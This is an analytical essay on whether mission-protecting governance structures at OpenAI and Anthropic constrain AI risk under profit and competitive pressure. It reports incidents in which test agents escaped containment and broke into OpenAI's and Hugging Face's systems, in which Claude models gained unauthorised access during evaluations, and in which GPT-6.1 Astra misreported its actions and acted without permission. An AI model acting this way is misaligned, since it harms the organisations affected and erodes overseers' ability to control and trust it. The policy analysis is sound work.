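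The charge about safety pledges is accurate, though "quietly" seems unfair for a change to a published policy. The charge about self-improving AI also has support in Anthropic's documents. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as making self-improvement the core business plan and claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Even some of its staff are worried. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team there that stress-tests alignment (whether models do what people intend), said in September that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

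Anthropic does not seem to have answered the statement directly, but Amodei had replied to similar criticism in October from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Mowshowitz recounts that Calvin listed nine reasons he doubted the company, including the weaker pause policy, deals for $500 billion of computing power, and a leaked draft bill that would have overridden much of state AI law. Amodei called the spending ordinary business and conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of the other matters better, including the bill.

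He then gave his own list of decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including support for California's AI safety law SB 53, strict filters against biological weapons, the clash with the Pentagon, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a delay to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Amodei argues that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier.

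Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. The Mythos delay may be an example. Any company would worry about lawsuits and regulation if criminals used its model to break into computers. When Anthropic released a safeguarded successor in June, the US government ordered it suspended within days. The filters and the refusal to sell in China are harder to explain by profit. But none of the items Mowshowitz summarises is an action by the trust.

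### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's main failure of 2026 happened during its own tests, when AI agents got around the restrictions meant to contain them and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems between May and July. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues' account of a United Nations panel's findings.

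Managers may have had an earlier chance to prevent the attack. *The New York Times* reported that two employees had warned top executives by email months before that nobody was properly monitoring new models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go as fast as possible so the models could be released on time, and the company added no security measures. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the report, which relies on messages the newspaper saw and on the workers' own account.

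If that account is right, OpenAI's executives put the release schedule ahead of a safety warning months after the charter's mission-only clause took effect. The clause applies to directors, but the employees had written to executives, and it is unclear whether their warning reached the board or the Safety and Security Committee. A manager can keep a safety decision about monitoring from reaching the board by treating it as a scheduling problem.

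In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to calling the agents rogue because it draws attention away from such decisions by managers. They list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. These officials can demand internal emails, so they may find out who knew about the warnings.

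Anthropic had a smaller failure of the same kind. After OpenAI's disclosure, it searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Other developers may have had similar incidents without finding or reporting them, so these cases don't show that companies with guardians are more accident-prone.

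### Changes to OpenAI's safety teams

The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The *OpenAI Report Card* counts Preparedness as the fourth safety team that OpenAI has dissolved in about two years, after Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment.

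After a team is closed, its members may continue the same work elsewhere in the company. But a series of closures would still be a reason for the Safety and Security Committee to ask whether safety staff had lost influence. Managers appear to have made these changes, and there is no public evidence that the committee approved or opposed them.

In October, OpenAI fired safety staff who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three former employees published a letter answering allegations about their dismissal, and that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. The dispute does not establish that OpenAI punished them for raising concerns, but it would be worrying if the committee had not looked into the matter, because the committee depends on staff who are willing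 to report bad news.

### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI made a much more cautious decision in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing hard tasks without help, and that OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

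This closely resembles the example of the finished model whose behaviour worries the safety staff. Staff raised concerns, and OpenAI cancelled the launch. The cost was probably moderate, since OpenAI could still sell its existing models and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Profit could explain much of the decision. Businesses don't want software that misreports its own actions or exceeds its instructions, and another incident would have been disastrous while OpenAI was under investigation and preparing to sell shares. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI more credit. He notes that it had also recently paused development of other models over similar concerns, but he thinks a private company should not make such decisions.

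It is unclear whether the Safety and Security Committee had any part in cancelling Astra. Jackson describes the decision as "seemingly unilateral", and the public explanation came from Jain, who works for the company. The committee had made its two known requests for a delay by May, so neither concerned Astra. Those requests are the best evidence that a mission guardian at an AI company has used its power. Outsiders don't know which releases the requests concerned or how long the delays lasted, so they can't judge what the delays cost.

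Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a stricter test for any claim that someone can stop an AI system. The company should name the person responsible, give the date the arrangement began, publish a number that others can check, and describe a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. OpenAI meets part of this test and could meet more of it by publishing the committee's decisions. Anthropic has not reported any case where its trust stopped something.

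OpenAI had the same chief executive, charter and committee when its executives reportedly dismissed the warnings and when it later gave up Astra. Between those two decisions, a public disaster occurred and several official inquiries began. Paul Christiano had also joined the Foundation's board less than three weeks before the cancellation, so the guardian had changed slightly. But fear of another incident seems the more likely reason for the cancellation.

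### Founder control without a mission

Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, are a useful comparison because outside shareholders can't control them either. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes in Alphabet, Google's parent company. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority at Meta, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. These founders have much of the control needed to override shareholder primacy, but no charter requires them to use it for safety.

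Shareholders have already tried to influence AI policy at two of these companies. In 2024 the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Alphabet and Meta to report on the risk of misinformation from generative AI, and both proposals failed. A founder's votes can make such proposals look less popular than they are. Suppose a founder has 60% of the votes and opposes a proposal that half of the other votes support:

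total support = 40% × 50% = 20%

Even if every other shareholder supported the proposal, it would get only 40% of the vote. The proposals at Alphabet and Meta asked only for reports, and most shareholder proposals are advisory. SpaceX filed to go public only in 2026, so it has little history of such votes.

Freedom from shareholders does not seem to be enough to make a company cautious. Musk has warned about AI for years and backed SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, yet the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. The institute's reviewers also criticised xAI after its chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of people, including minors. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Meta's safety framework gives its board no power over releases.

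### How the companies score

The same index, published in July 2026, is the latest independent comparison of safety practices across the industry. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, such as testing for dangerous abilities, safety frameworks and plans for extreme risks. Seven experts reviewed evidence available up to June 3 and gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six results to get an overall score, where 4 is an A and 2 is a C.

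Governance grades partly reflect whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, so a company can earn a better score just for having a mission guardian. The last column removes this advantage by averaging only the letter grades in the other five areas. These averages are approximate because the letter grades are rounded.

| Company | Mission guardian? | Overall score | Governance grade | Score without governance |
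|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | B | 2.5 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C | 2.1 |
| Google DeepMind | No | 2.01 | C- | 2.0 |
| Meta | No | 1.32 | D+ | 1.0 |
| xAI | No | 0.65 | F | 0.5 |

The two companies with guardians rank first and second with or without the governance scores, but without them OpenAI is barely ahead of Google DeepMind. The gap between Google DeepMind and xAI, neither of which has a guardian, is much larger. No company scored above D+ on plans for extreme risks. The remaining four companies, three from China and one from France, all scored below 1.

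The index relies mainly on what companies publish, and ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing. A high score may therefore reflect disclosure more than safety, as with the ratings that made the Business Roundtable's signatories look better than they were. Of the five companies in the table, only xAI did not return the institute's survey. The evidence ends before the Hugging Face attack became public and before OpenAI cancelled Astra.

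Bias against Anthropic is a smaller concern. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, signed the November statement against the company, and one reviewer runs Encode, where Amodei's critic Calvin works, but Anthropic still came first. Ranking it above its rivals is consistent with calling it unsafe, since the top overall grade was only a C+.

### Why five companies cannot settle the question

Suppose that guardians have no effect and that the five American companies finish in a random order. The chance that the two with guardians take the first two places is:

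2/5 × 1/4 = 1/10

A result that would happen by luck one time in ten is weak evidence. Comparing more companies would reduce the role of luck but would not remove selection bias. Anthropic's founders cared about safety before they created the trust, so they would probably have tested their models carefully without it. The companies also differ in age, products, customers and wealth, and there are too few of them to adjust for all these differences.

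Individual decisions are more informative than the scores because one can ask who made them. The table includes only decisions with some public evidence.

| Decision | Who seems to have decided | Known role of the guardian | Does profit explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Claude, 2022 | Founders | The trust did not exist | Probably not |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, 2026 | Dario Amodei | None | Only partly |
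| Anthropic drops its unilateral pause pledge, 2026 | Managers and the board | No known objection | Yes |
| OpenAI continues tests despite warnings, 2026 | Executives | None | Yes |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Managers and safety staff | None | Largely |
| OpenAI's committee requests two delays, by May 2026 | The committee | Requested the delays | Unknown |

Leaders' beliefs best explain the two decisions that profit explains least. But beliefs do not always favour caution. Amodei believes that a careful company must stay at the frontier, and that belief also justifies the spending and the race that his critics object to. In September 2026 he called for the industry to slow down, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Yet Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as ruling out a unilateral slowdown.

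Market position affects which of these beliefs a company can act on. Anthropic could lose a $200 million contract because it had many other customers, and OpenAI could cancel one model because it had others to sell. Neither decision required the company to fall behind for long, whereas the pause pledges could have. All four companies weakened those pledges.

Legal structure may have helped in ways that are hard to observe. Amodei could refuse the Pentagon without fearing that shareholders would accuse him of breaching his duties, and a manager may abandon a risky plan because she expects a guardian to object. The effect would be clearer if a guardian publicly blocked a launch that managers wanted, or if a company changed its chief executive but kept the same guardian. Amodei has led Anthropic since it was founded, and Altman has led OpenAI throughout its time under the new charter, so neither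 company has yet shown whether its mission would survive a leader who cared less about it.

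## Can company rules withstand competition and the need for capital?

A charter can stop shareholders from replacing a cautious board, but the company still needs money, chips and skilled staff, and its rivals can keep working while it pauses. These pressures can force it to abandon its mission even when shareholders lack the votes to do so. Company rules are most likely to hold when a pause is short or rivals must pause too, and only governments can reliably make rivals pause.

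### How takeovers wear down a mission

Hart and Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for mission drift, the gradual loss of a social mission under commercial pressure. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* sets out their argument, which starts with a founder who lists a "clean" company on a stock exchange. A bidder then offers shareholders a higher price because it plans to make more money in a way that harms other people. Each shareholder weighs the extra money against the harm, but counts the harm only in proportion to how likely her own decision is to cause it.

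Suppose the company has a million equal shareholders. The bid would pay each of them $10 more than her shares are worth now, and the new owner would do $50 million of damage. A sole owner who cared half as much about the damage as about her own money would refuse, because half of $50 million is more than the $10 million premium. A small shareholder with a one in 10 million chance of deciding the outcome compares her $10 with:

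0.5 × $50 million / 10 million = $2.50

Every shareholder sells, although each would have refused if the decision had been hers alone. Directors who foresee this may adopt the harmful strategy themselves to keep bidders away. Hart and Zingales add that boards tend to think the law requires them to maximise shareholder value, so they can adopt the strategy even without a bidder.

Proposed remedies include charter clauses, shares with extra votes and boards like those of charitable foundations. OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted versions of these, and a hostile takeover of either is now very unlikely. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* asks whether AI companies that weaken shareholders are "solving for the wrong variable". Both companies gave large stakes to employees and suppliers, whom the paper calls superstakeholders. These superstakeholders want profit as shareholders do, and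 they can also cripple the company by withdrawing work or computing power that it can't easily replace.

The article offers only acknowledged speculation about how much this explains Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023. But its argument doesn't depend on that case, and the sums involved have grown greatly since the article appeared in early 2025.

### Paying for computing power

Anthropic has promised to buy much more computing power than its current revenue could pay for. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) takes its figures from the November 10 amendment to the company's registration statement. Of the $900.9 billion, about $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*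 (Rijo, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year at the same rate, and the operating loss at $567 million.

Anthropic's customers have made much weaker commitments to it. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its own commitments.

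A six-month delay to one model would not bankrupt Anthropic. The company received $91.6 billion from its public share sale and $26.0 billion from a private sale to business partners (Anthropic, 2026), and Zinner puts the total after fees at about $117 billion. That would cover the year's commitments with some $46 billion to spare even if revenue stopped, and existing models would keep earning money during a delay. Anthropic could also get out of some contracts. When its commitments totaled $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion of that was conditional or came with termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

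A pause of two or three years would be much harder. Customers would probably move to better models while Anthropic's payments kept rising, and the company could run short of money even if no shareholder voted against the pause. To keep a long pause possible, a mission guardian would need a say over spending contracts years before a dangerous model existed. For that, Anthropic's trust would have to rely on the directors it chooses.

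### Suppliers that own shares

OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft shows how much an AI company can depend on a supplier. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts that Altman once told an interviewer OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The figure comes from accounts made public through the press, not from a regulatory filing.

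Anthropic buys from more suppliers, and several of them are among its largest owners. Zinner reports that Amazon held 14.6% of the stock after the listing and Google held 13.4%. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) values Amazon's convertible notes at $152.8 billion at the offer price. Google also joined Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom and three other companies in the $26.0 billion private sale.

The suppliers' shares carry no general votes, but their contracts give them other ways to influence the company. Rijo found that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, and has paid half. A long pause could make Anthropic miss such targets and lose the remaining money. Broadcom offered up to $42 billion in notes to help pay for chips, at 9% interest that accumulates rather than being paid in cash. If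 Anthropic borrowed the full amount, a year's interest would add about $3.8 billion to its debt, whether or not it had released anything.

Zinner points out that having these rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The suppliers also have mixed interests. Google and Microsoft sell competing AI, so they might win customers during a pause even as their Anthropic shares lost value. Because Anthropic has several suppliers, it is less exposed to a threat from any one of them than OpenAI was in 2023.

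### Employees paid in shares

About 5,300 Anthropic employees reportedly held $232 billion of equity when the company listed, an average of about $44 million each (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). If the total includes the founders' shares, worth roughly $140 billion at the offer price, the average for everyone else is about $17 million.

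Employees who are paid only a salary usually prefer a stable employer, because they could lose their jobs if a gamble fails. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that owning shares reverses this preference, especially for AI specialists, who can easily find other work. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, outside investors considered valuing employees' shares at zero. Three months later, with Altman back, employees sold shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion.

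A stock market listing may weaken this pressure, since an employee who can sell her shares and spread the money across other investments has less to lose from a delay. Wealth also makes it easier to resign on principle. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said AI companies were "gambling with our lives". But each such resignation leaves the guardian with one fewer ally on the staff.

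*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that companies could instead give employees more shares if they meet safety goals over, say, three years, but it identifies two difficulties. Safety is hard to measure, so whoever measures it would have great influence over pay, and some dangers may appear only after the shares have been paid out. It suggests that an outside body like Anthropic's trust would be the best judge.

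It also suggests a bond that the company need not repay if it meets a social goal. In the hypothetical launch described earlier, shareholders expected to gain $10 billion. If launching without the delay meant having to repay a $10 billion bond, that gain would disappear. But it would be difficult to find investors who would lend $10 billion hoping that the company would meet the goal and keep the money.

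### When a rival keeps going

Anthropic says in *The Long Term Benefit Trust* that the trust can help stop the company's leaders from "prioritizing being the first to market above all other objectives". But a board that does not want to be first may still decide not to pause.

Suppose two companies, A and B, are each deciding whether to pause work on a risky model. If they do the same thing, each earns $10 billion. If only one continues, it earns $18 billion and the other earns $2 billion. The expected harm to outsiders is $40 billion if both continue, $30 billion if one does and nothing if neither does. A board that counts each dollar of outside harm as 50 cents, whichever company causes it, would value the outcomes as follows, in billions of dollars:

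| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A: +10, B: +10 | A: −13, B: +3 |
| A continues | A: +3, B: −13 | A: −10, B: −10 |

Each board will pause if it is sure the other will. If it expects the other to continue, it will continue too, because pausing alone would cost it $8 billion and prevent only $10 billion of harm, which it values at $5 billion. On these figures, a board will pause only if it thinks there is at least a 30% chance that its rival will pause.

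Now suppose B's board counts a dollar of outside harm as only 20 cents. B will continue whatever A does. A knows this and will continue too, because its board would pause alone only if it counted outside harm at more than 80 cents on the dollar. Yet B would also be better off if both paused, an outcome it values at $10 billion, compared with $2 billion if both continue. So even a company that cares little about outsiders can have reason to support a rule that binds everyone.

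In September 2026, the chiefs of the leading AI companies said that AI was advancing too fast and that none of them could slow it alone. Dario Amodei added that democracies feel they must stay ahead of China. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as also ruling out slowing down alone.

The example may overstate how decisive competition is. The pausing company loses $8 billion because customers switch quickly, but a company with loyal customers or a long lead would lose less. A board may also exaggerate its rivals' progress, or use that progress as an excuse for a launch it wants anyway.

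### Can a careful company raise standards?

Anthropic defends staying in the race by arguing that a leading company can set standards that others follow. The best recent evidence for this also comes from September 2026, when Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed fifty older safeguards in other fields and found that almost all began with one party adopting one rule without waiting for the rest. Banks, for example, agreed to supervise one another before the law required it.

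That history is encouraging, but a review of safeguards that lasted will miss many that one company tried and nobody copied. OpenAI also had its own reasons to welcome evaluators, since its agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier. And giving outsiders access is a small sacrifice compared with stopping work on a valuable model.

Companies have been less likely to follow a rival's example when it meant giving up more. Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, but OpenAI still released ChatGPT. Anthropic later dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened their commitments. Rivals appear to copy a careful company when they give up little by doing so, or when customers and officials are likely to demand the same step. This benefit has to be weighed against the pressure that another strong competitor puts on every other company to hurry.

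### The case for public rules

Roberto Tallarita applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies in December 2023, soon after Altman's return. According to the governance magazine Board Agenda, he concluded that company rules may help during a transition but cannot replace government control of catastrophic risks. He argued that if AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug". He thought the best hope for private governance was to make safety profitable, but did not know whether this was possible.

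Strine compares competition to a football match with a weak referee, in which even the cleanest players commit fouls by the second half to survive. He would not let a company defend itself by saying that it didn't understand how its AI worked. He proposes strict liability, which could give way to a test of fault once companies can reliably prove that they took proper care. He also wants countries to cooperate, because a dangerous model can do harm anywhere and companies may move to wherever liability is weakest.

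Petrin is more confident in existing law. He thinks courts can trace most AI harms to a company's failures in design, testing or supervision, and he favours judging the company as a whole instead of looking for one employee at fault. But he identifies two gaps. A company may take reasonable care and still cause harm nobody could foresee, or a legal claim may require an intention no person had. The first gap is more worrying for frontier AI, and strict liability would close it.

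Company governance is still a useful complement to regulation, because a board can act on a danger before regulators hear of it. Tallarita wanted boards with more "cognitive distance", meaning directors who see the risks differently from the people building the technology, and wanted them to spend more time on the job.

A company with a protected mission can also campaign for rules that bind it. Compared with continuing, company A in the two-company example gives up $8 billion if it pauses alone but loses nothing if a law makes both companies pause. Supporting such a law may therefore be the most useful thing a mission-driven board can do, and it is much easier to sustain than pausing alone.

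### How rules change what shareholders want

Liability makes shareholders take harm to outsiders into account only up to the amount the company or its insurers can pay. Nolan quotes a warning in Anthropic's filing that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI accident.

Audits can also change shareholders' minds by changing their estimate of the risk. In the hypothetical launch, shareholders gained only if the chance of disaster was below 2%. If an independent auditor examined the model and told them the chance was 3%, they would want to wait, even if they cared no more about strangers than before.

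Penalties matter too, if they are large enough. Suppose a regulator could suspend sales for three months when a company launched without a required audit. A suspension would cost Anthropic about $17 billion in revenue at its current size, while most of its computing bills would continue. Shareholders who expected a $10 billion gain from launching without the audit would prefer to wait if they thought the chance of being caught was above 59%.

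Transparency laws support both methods, because insurers, investors and courts can't respond to a danger they don't know about. These laws also help with the problem of rivals, since a board that can verify that its competitor has paused is far more likely to pause than one relying on a chief executive's word.

### Where the rules stand

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. A company that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty, which turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a ten-thousandth of what shareholders expected to gain from the hypothetical launch. A company may also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.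 The law does not require an outside audit.

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for all AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard to apply. Because the accord is voluntary, a company can also ignore an auditor's warning without breaking any law.

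California's November lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack could have stronger effects. The state wants penalties and an injunction, which could change how OpenAI tests its models. If Petrin is right that rulings against companies shape what courts expect of directors, a judgment would also be a warning to other boards. But a judgment would come long after the attack, and OpenAI could settle first.

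US antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint slowdown could look like one because it would delay better products. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made such an agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, as the Associated Press (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The claim may fail, since chief executives can voice similar opinions without agreeing to anything, but it could still make company lawyers nervous about safety talks.

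Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for such talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (US Chamber of Commerce, 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable, because companies could use safety as an excuse to keep prices high or shut out smaller rivals. A law requiring every developer to pause would avoid most of this problem, and antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby for one together.
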